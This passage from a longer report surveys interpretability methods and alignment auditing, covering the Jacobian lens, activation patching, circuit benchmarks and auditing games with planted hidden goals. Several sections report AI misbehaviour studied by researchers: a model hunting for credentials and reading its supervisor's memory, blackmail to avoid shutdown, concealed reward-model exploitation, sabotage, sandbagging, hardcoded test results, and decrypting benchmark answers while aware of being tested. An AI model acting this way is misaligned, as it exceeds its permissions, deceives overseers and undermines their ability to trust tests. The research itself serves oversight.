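The expression in brackets is a table called a Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in a last-layer activation changes as one number in the activation *h* at the chosen layer increases. The researchers average these tables over 1,000 prompts, and over the current position and all later ones. They use many prompts because a table from only one would also reflect how a concept happens to be used in that prompt.

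They read an activation by multiplying it by *J* and comparing the result with the vocabulary, as in the logit lens. In the earlier example, the activation (1, 2) gave "web" a higher score than "spider". Suppose the rows of *J* are (0.5, 1) and (0, 1). Then *J* · *h* is (2.5, 2), and "spider" scores higher than "web". The activation pointed towards "web" in the last layer's coordinates, but on average it makes the model more likely to output "spider".

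The same calculation gives every word a direction at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. They compare it to the global workspace, which comes from a neuroscientific theory of what makes information consciously accessible. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example that people adjust their posture without noticing but can describe a plan to go shopping. According to the theory, the plan is consciously accessible because the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

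The study takes no position on whether language models have experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache wrote a commentary on the study, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after several rounds of discussion with Anthropic. Some of their questions led to further experiments.

### Inserting and swapping thoughts

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have inserted a thought into its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the direction for "lightning" while the model was reading the user's message, it reported lightning. The word appeared only where the reply named the thought, so the direction wasn't just forcing it out at every opportunity. Across many concepts, the model reported the inserted one in most trials.

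To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each concept's direction an activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, they asked the model to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

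On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests the "spider" direction did not already contain the number 8.

If the J-space is a workspace, different processes should be able to use the same direction. The researchers tested this by replacing the direction for France with the one for China while the model answered questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the correct answers for China. Swaps worked less consistently across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures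 involved concepts that had been only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. To find out what this part contributes, the researchers took average activations for many concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part had about 6 to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped that item for another before the model named it. Swapping the inside part brought the new item into the model's top five answers 59% of the time. Swapping the outside part, adjusted to the same strength, did so only 5% of the time, and swapping the word directions did so 88% of the time.

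Some of this difference follows from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. Two-step questions are a fairer test, since the model never says the intermediate concept. The researchers represented these concepts differently and found that swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the part outside it. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the 28% fell to 6%.

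### What the lens misses

The lens finds what a model is disposed to say, but a model can also use information it isn't disposed to say. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

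In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the length or for something that depended on it.

The effects were similarly uneven when the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position across a wide range of layers. The model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but its performance on multiple-choice questions and judging a text's sentiment barely changed.

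Other gaps come from how the lens works. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that a reader has to put together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly unreadable, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether there is nothing there to put into words or the lens fails to find it. Some lists in later layers make no sense either.

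On the other hand, the lens takes little compute to use once researchers have calculated *J*. Reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication per layer and a comparison with the vocabulary, whereas an NLA has to write hundreds of tokens. Outsiders can also use the lens on open models, and *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example.

Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging transcripts that deserve a closer look, but do not consider it sufficient for monitoring. A model may well need the J-space to work out how to deceive someone. But if training has rewarded the same deception often enough, it could become as automatic as continuing a text in Spanish, and the lens might show nothing unusual.

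## Testing explanations by intervening on the model

An explanation of how a network computes something implies predictions about what will happen if part of the computation changes. Researchers test these predictions mainly by removing something from the activations (ablation), copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another (activation patching), or adding a direction to the activations (steering). Many of the results above rely on such tests, including swapping Texas for California and turning a rabbit into a mouse, but the tests can also mislead.

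### How to measure the effect of a patch

A language model should complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, is one of the most studied in the field. To find which parts of the network determine the answer, a researcher writes a second version in which Mary gives the apple, so the right answer is "John", then runs the model on both versions and saves the activations.

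The usual measure is based on logits, the scores that the model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. Let *d* be the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The researcher copies one activation from the original (clean) run into the altered (corrupted) run, lets the model finish, and calculates

effect = (*d*(patched) − *d*(corrupted)) / (*d*(clean) − *d*(corrupted))

If *d* is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch, the effect is 3/5 = 0.6, meaning that the copied activation restored 60% of the difference between the two runs.

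*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary. If two attention heads both carry the name and either one is enough, copying in either head's clean output restores the answer, but corrupting one head in the clean run has no effect because the other still works. A researcher who ran only the second test would wrongly dismiss both heads.

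The results also depend on the choice of measure. If only two answers are possible, raising *d* from −4 to −2 raises the probability of "Mary" by 10 percentage points, while raising it from −1 to 1 adds 46, although the patch adds 2 to *d* both times. In tests on GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of a sentence's subject looked much more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

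Ablation needs no second input, because researchers replace an activation with zero or with its average. But this can put the network in a state that no real text produces, and that unusual state may itself cause the damage. Patching uses only values that real inputs produce, which is one reason the guide recommends it over ablation in most situations. Steering carries a risk similar to ablation's, because a large enough push in any direction will make a model incoherent.

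### Present, used, complete

Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention, because a probe can only show that the information is present in the model's activations. Anthropic published a simple example in May 2026. When a model answers the question "What is the color of grass?", two active features have very similar descriptions, and both seem to be about green. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other changes nothing. The second feature concerns the numerical codes for colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed this feature, the model gave the code for blue.

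Whether an explanation is complete is a further question, because a part that the model uses may account for only a little of what it does. To measure completeness, researchers keep the circuit they have found and replace everything outside it with activations from a different input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the circuit's faithfulness as

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

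where *m* is the logit difference and "nothing" means that the researchers have replaced every component. If *m* is 4 for the whole model, −1 for nothing and 3 for the circuit, *f* is 0.8.

If the aim is to explain the model's computation, *f* should be close to 1, not as high as possible. Some components make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out might reach an *m* of 6, which gives an *f* of 1.4. That circuit does the task better than the model, so it describes the model poorly.

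### The security features in Claude Mythos Preview

Astral Codex Ten reported that security-risk features helped restrain Claude Mythos Preview, which became more aggressive without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a different result.

In the session used for the experiment, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials, and the user replied that the model had done this before. The model then searched the file system for credentials and later tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at times, most strongly when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

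Anthropic had the model continue this session many times while steering it along the feature's direction. Both suppressing and amplifying the feature made the model search for credentials less. When the researchers suppressed it, the model didn't consider reading the memory and went about the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it, the model often stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused.

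The first result suggests that the feature promotes the search, and the second suggests that it restrains the model. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the risky action and its badness, so that weak activation makes the model more likely to consider the action, while strong activation triggers a refusal. In some other settings, moderate amplification did increase the misbehaviour, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths. So Astral Codex Ten was right that these features can restrain the model, but the evidence for this comes from amplifying them.

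Anthropic also notes that the emotion directions closest to this feature are all negative, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". This is weak support because the cosine similarity is only 0.13.

The label "unsafe and risky code" accurately described when the feature was active, but not how the feature would affect the model's behaviour. A single intervention would not have shown this either. Researchers had to steer in both directions, at several strengths, and read the transcripts to see why the search had stopped.

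A related experiment shows how poorly labels can predict effects. Anthropic took internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session off just before that action and had Mythos Preview continue. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect. The finding is more convincing because positive emotion directions were also more active just before destructive actions in the unsteered transcripts.

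These experiments used earlier versions of the model. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so a developer can't assume that a result from one version holds for the next.

### Predicting which features will matter

Since testing every feature in every situation is impractical, it would help to know in advance which ones are worth testing. In its May 2026 update, Anthropic measured how well descriptions predict this. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that one, and its score was

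(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing averages 0.5. When Opus had only the texts that activate each feature most, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the output tokens that each feature directly promotes improved the score to 0.446. When the researchers instead added the later features that each feature influences most, Opus scored 0.381, and with all three kinds of information it scored 0.355.

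The list helps because a feature affects the output largely through other features. For example, several features seemed to be about desperation, but only one was connected to later features for acting on it. The others were connected to features for discussing it. In a test scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown, amplifying that one feature made it blackmail someone, and amplifying the others had no effect. Ten groups is a small sample, and even the best score is far from 0, so researchers still have to run the intervention.

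### Many explanations for one small network

Competing explanations can all pass every intervention test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the tests used in mechanistic interpretability similarly single out one explanation.

Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network could do this in several ways. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if only the first condition holds. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either condition holds. A mechanistic explanation should establish which method the network uses and where in the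 network it runs.

The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical operations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where swapping activations had exactly the effects expected from the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

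As the researchers widened the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but no network had only one interpretation.

These logical functions have just four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so many explanations can fit by accident. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which should rule out more explanations. But the same search also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

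One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. That may be enough for a developer who wants to correct a known fault. It is less reassuring if two explanations predict the same behavior on every tested input but different behavior in an untested situation.

### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and for 30 + 47 it is 0. If the algorithm runs on 17 + 25 but takes its carry from 30 + 47, it returns 32 instead of 42. The researcher makes the same swap in the network by copying the activations thought to hold the carry from the 30 + 47 run into the 17 + 25 run. If the model also outputs 32, this supports the hypothesis. The share of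 such swaps in which the model and the algorithm agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The carry may be spread over many neurons, so researchers need a mapping that separates it from the rest of the activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a mapping by adjusting it until the swaps work. Standard DAS uses only rotations, which means assuming that the network represents each variable along a few directions.

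*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a restriction, researchers can map any algorithm onto any network that solves the same task. The proof rests on two fairly weak assumptions. Each layer must keep enough information to identify the input, and for every possible output, each layer must have some activation that leads to it. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then act roughly like a lookup table. It can identify the inputs, find what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and produce an activation that leads to that answer. In that case, the mapping performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

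This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible mappings between an algorithm for the Mary and John task and small language models with random weights, which could not do the task. The mappings reached 100% accuracy.

The obvious response is to allow only linear mappings. In the same experiments, linear mappings approached perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, roughly in step with its ability to do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that no pretrained large language model was known at the time to represent a causal variable non-linearly, but linear mappings would miss any such cases.

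Another way to answer this objection is to test the mapping on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible mapping failed, apparently because it had memorised the training names.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that linear mappings also have a problem, because they can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for "woman" and −1 for "man" but has no effect on the output. The second number determines the verb, with "are" if positive and "is" if negative. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so the model correctly writes "is" after both.

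Now a researcher swaps only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). Copying this part from "the woman" to "the man" adds (1, 1), giving (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". Anyone who saw only this swap might wrongly conclude that the model uses a noun's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

DAS found such parasite features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had described a similar illusion involving a normally dormant direction, whereas here the model normally uses the output direction. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

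### Circuits in real language models

Researchers cannot list every possible explanation of a large language model, but they can check whether the circuits they find are stable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of pretrained models on two-step questions. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

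The level of detail at which a circuit is described also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits across five models. Circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and feed-forward layers, were consistent for a given task but overlapped heavily with the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task but not consistent. The paper concludes that whole components are too coarse to isolate a mechanism, while single neurons are too fine to characterise the task in general.

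Some of the inconsistency may reflect real differences within the model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from variants of one task could share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples, which suggests that a model may solve the same task in several ways. If so, averaging over all the examples would produce a circuit that combines several mechanisms.

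The measured effect of an intervention also depends partly on chance, but researchers usually report it as a single number. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes confidence intervals that remain valid even if researchers check results as they come in or focus their tests on suspected failures. *Position* (2026) audits ten well-known papers and argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims.

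### Benchmarks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods on the same tasks and models. Its tasks include the Mary and John sentences, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school-level science questions. It scores methods partly on private test data, which contains new names for the Mary and John task.

The first part of MIB tests methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and average its distance from 1. A perfect score is 0, and random circuits score about 0.7.

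Patching every connection separately takes too long in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the rate at which the output responds to small changes in it. A refined version that averages this rate over several steps between the two inputs did best overall. It scored 0.03 for GPT-2 on the Mary and John task and 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B on the harder science questions. A method that used only the similarity between activations, without estimating causal effects, sometimes did worse than random circuits.

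Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. On this model, one version of attribution patching had an AUROC of 0.81, while exact patching had 0.28, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Exact patching may have done worse because it was too slow to run on as many examples. It also tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many change at once.

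The second part tests whether methods can isolate a variable, such as the carry in addition. The table gives the share of swaps that had the predicted effect in Llama 3.1 8B at each method's best layer.

| What the researchers swap | Position of the right answer | Carry in addition | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 91% | 65% | 83% |
| Selected entries of the activation | 73% | 58% | 80% |
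| Selected SAE features | 65% | 55% | 72% |
| The whole activation | 68% | 45% | 62% |

DAS did best, as expected, because it learns its directions from the variable in question. SAE features did no better than the untransformed entries of the activation, and in these three cases they did worse. This agrees with DeepMind's finding that SAEs add little when researchers already know what they are looking for.

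No method clearly found the carry, and for Gemma 2 2B the results were no better than chance. The models may represent the carry non-linearly, or they may not carry at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, seemed to add numbers by combining a rough estimate with a separately calculated last digit.

The test is informative only when a method has to change one variable and leave the others alone. Easier cases can make any method look good. For the final answer to the colour questions, swapping the whole activation worked 100% of the time at the best layer, because the swap replaces all the information represented at that point.

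*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB. In the circuit part, the best entries combined several methods or discarded connections whose effects varied between samples. The gains were mostly small and did not hold in every case. The entry that discarded unstable connections scored 0.02 for GPT-2 on the Mary and John task, slightly better than attribution patching. For Llama 3.1 8B on the colour questions, it scored 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

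In the variable part, the only competing team improved the scores substantially with non-linear mappings. The 2025 proof is a reason for caution, because a better score may come from a more powerful mapping rather than a better account of the model. Private test data protect only against mappings that fail on new examples.

*Pando* (2026) tests prediction more directly. It uses models that follow a known decision tree, which researchers have trained to explain their behaviour truthfully, falsely or not at all. A method succeeds only if it predicts a model's behaviour in new cases better than black-box methods do.

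## Audits of models with deliberately hidden goals

Nobody can tell how good an audit of an ordinary model was, because nobody knows what there was to find. If the auditors report nothing, the model may be harmless or they may have missed something. Researchers therefore test alignment audits (structured investigations of whether a model has unwanted goals or tendencies) on model organisms. In these tests, called auditing games, one group plants a fault in a model and another looks for it without knowing what it is. Researchers can then score the auditors' findings against the planted fault.

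### A model that exploits its graders

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes the best-known auditing game. The model's hidden goal is to write whatever it believes reward models will score highly, even when this makes its answers worse for the user.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages in the model's training. First, the model continued pretraining on text that included invented documents about a University of Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as an aversion to advice to see a doctor. Then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

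The biases left out of the second stage show whether the model learned a goal or only a collection of habits. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B with a simpler training method. That model also exploited the held-out biases more after training, although its training data only described them.

The same goal includes concealment, because one of the invented biases is that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that training flaws affect a model's behaviour. Before its concealment training, the Llama model attributed its odd habits to biases in reward models when a user asked about them, and cited the Oxford study. Afterwards it almost never admitted to the goal, even when the questioner already knew about it.

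### Four human teams

Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams who did not know how it had been trained. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only send prompts and read replies, and did not find the goal.

The successful teams looked at SAE features, searched the training data, and got the model to write in a role other than the assistant's. For example, an auditor can have the model write the user's next message, a task its concealment training did not cover. This revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Having the model complete a third-person text about an assistant that behaves strangely did so in 11.4%. Neither method worked on the Llama replication, so their success seems to depend on details of the training.

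The exercise is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't show which kind, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think access to the data was crucial.

### Replacing the teams with agents

Unlike a human team, an AI agent can replay the game without remembering the answer, so researchers can give it different tools and compare how often it succeeds. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so the rates could be lower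 on an unfamiliar model.

Interpretability tools and data search were key to the agent's success, but the SAE's usefulness depended on its training data. Agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the successful SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for the incriminating text. This success may not carry over to natural faults, which probably won't come with documents describing them.

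The open replication gives a slightly more hopeful result. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a standard SAE that had never been trained on the invented documents. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's replies, they found one that responded to mentions of the Oxford study and to many of the biases, including unnecessary decimal places and unwanted film recommendations. But in the original Llama model, the feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry, so its usual label would not have led an auditor to reward models. The researchers already knew the hidden goal, and they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

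### Finding the goal without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the auditing game harder for their NLA, which describes activations in words. They trained both the NLA and a new SAE only on generic data. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the published game. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model had knowledge of its biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that it had a preference for chocolate.

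In this test, mentioned earlier, the NLA raised the agent's success rate from less than 3% to between 12 and 15%. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and read in the NLA's output that this was an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual biases but none for the idea connecting them, and it did not reliably help in any version of the test.

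There are two reasons for caution about the NLA's success. The researchers had extended the earlier game's grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, although they checked the grader against their own judgments of 22 reports. The NLA also started as a copy of the model organism, so it had the invented study in its own weights and could have recalled it instead of reading it from the activation. The activation oracle based on Qwen3 did something similar when it answered questions about censored topics without receiving any activations. But memory alone doesn't easily explain why the result depended on which layer the NLA read. An auditor can use the answer either way, but it is evidence of what the model was computing only if the NLA read it from the activation.

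When agents could search the pretraining data, they did not need the NLA, which if anything distracted them. They searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents did worse when they had the data from every stage of training, because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and searched mostly there. The NLA raised the success rate in that version, but it never significantly increased the number of individual biases that agents found.

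### AuditBench

The results above all concern one hidden goal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a benchmark with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker method that showed it only answers that didn't confess or a stronger one that also penalized confessions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

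Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger concealment training reduced confessions from about 51% of tests to about 2% in models trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% in models trained on conversations.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which investigated each target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With only ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

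The best tools were black-box. In text completion, the target continues a raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's message, and in prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the target's reply. These techniques didn't help when the agent had to use them by itself, but when a second model wrote up to 100 varied inputs and ran them all at once, success rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling.

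White-box tools helped only with the easiest targets, those trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On targets with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Activation oracles were among the better tools, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little. Steering the target towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, because the steered model often reported faults it didn't have.

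Some tools had large effects that the averages don't show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws, and the agent found this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It succeeded in 8 runs when guided by SAE features about AI governance and in 14 with an activation oracle, but also in 15 with each of two black-box methods, prefilling and text completion. User sampling helped the agent find the special treatment of Anthropic researchers, which no white-box tool did, because the target generated users who said they worked at Anthropic.

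The comparison probably understates what white-box tools can do. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools all used the same 50 generic prompts, and the agent could not apply them to a suspicious conversation of its own. A behaviour that appears only in certain situations may leave faint traces on generic prompts. By contrast, the agent could guide the black-box tools by suggesting what to try next.

AuditBench also doesn't measure the rate of false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right. Auditors may also miss some behaviours because the models don't reliably show them. When *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, only seven showed their documented behaviour in more than half of the responses meant to trigger it and clearly more often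 than an untrained control. The paper's detection method worked on all seven.

### When the evidence is there but the auditor misses it

Some tools that produced good evidence did not improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they assessed separately from the investigation whether each tool's output contained strong clues to the hidden behaviour.

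The agent sometimes didn't use the tool it was given, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never tried it. In other runs it followed false leads, or had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A stronger auditor might have made the connection, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

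Evidence can also get lost in a summary. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign models. An automated auditor tested them in about 2,100 conversations, using only behavioural methods. Its overall report and average scores exposed just one saboteur. The auditor had almost always flagged the other two models' sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but these flags were lost among thousands of conversations with milder problems. A human researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours.

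Nobody had trained these sabotaging models to hide their goals, and one wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic", so white-box tools would have added little here.

Interpretability tools are more likely to matter when a model's outputs show no sign of what it is hiding. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. The auditors could not reliably identify which ones. Black-box methods failed because the underperforming models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Linear probes were more promising, but the red team could defeat a naive use of them.

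### Are planted faults easier to find?

The main objection to all these experiments is that a fault planted by a short, specialised round of training may look different inside the network from one that arises by itself. The direction in which this biases the results is unclear. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a post about the sandbagging study, notes that fine-tuning may create unusually strong internal signals that probes can easily detect. On the other hand, the red team trained its models to underperform whenever a password was missing, so the models didn't need to reason about when to do it. A model that decided this for itself would probably have to reason about the decision, and its chain of thought might reveal this.

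There is direct evidence that planted faults can be too easy to find with methods that read activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model and its original version on text seemingly unrelated to the fine-tuning and took the difference between their activations. This difference often revealed what the fine-tuning was about, and an agent that could read it or steer with it identified the purpose of the training much better than black-box agents did. Ordinary chat training left far weaker traces. The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of model organisms.

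In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models with about a billion parameters. In the most realistic method, they altered part of the data from a model's original preference training, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else. They also trained "student" models on transcripts written by the models with quirks. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the training until the versions of a model showed the quirk about equally often.

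Activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens all gave very different results depending on how a quirk was trained into the model. No training method consistently made quirks easiest to detect, but the realistic method often produced some of the hardest to detect. Quirks were also generally much harder to detect in the student models. A success rate from a single model organism can therefore reflect the training method as much as the tool. The models were tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect in a large model is unknown.

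One response is to aim explicitly for realistic model organisms. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes optimising a model organism for several criteria at once and checking that its activations and chain of thought look natural. Another response is to test the tools on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent search for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models and edit the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

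Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs, all of which had helped in auditing games, did not improve its predictions. The result was the same with other predictors, and after Claude Fable 5 had optimised the use of the tools overnight. The tools changed some answers, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA's output included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

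This is the strongest evidence that success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones, but the task also changed. In an auditing game, the agent has to discover a behaviour it hasn't seen, whereas here the transcript showed the behaviour and the predictor had to work out its cause. A tool could be useless for working out causes and still point an auditor to a behaviour worth investigating.

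## Internal evidence in the assessment of frontier models before release

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and why they decided to release it. A pre-release assessment, unlike an auditing game, has no planted fault to score the findings against. Anthropic's cards have included evidence from the models' activations since 2025. Most of it concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which affects how far anyone can trust the other tests.

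### What a test measures when the model recognises it

A behavioural test predicts how a model will act in use only if the model would act the same way in both situations. Suppose a model recognises a share *q* of its tests. The rate of misbehaviour that the developer sees is

observed rate = *q* · *r* + (1 − *q*) · *u*

where *r* is the rate in tests that the model recognises and *u* is the rate in tests that it takes for real use. If the model recognises 80% of its tests, behaves perfectly in those and misbehaves in 5% of the others, the developer sees a rate of 1%. In similar situations in real use, the rate would be 5%.

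A model's recognition that it is being tested can also distort the results of ability tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypted the answers.

Developers can't easily train evaluation awareness away. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in training models not to scheme. The researchers filtered the early training data to remove every example that showed evaluation awareness, but awareness still rose over a short run of training.

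### First results from Claude Sonnet 4.5

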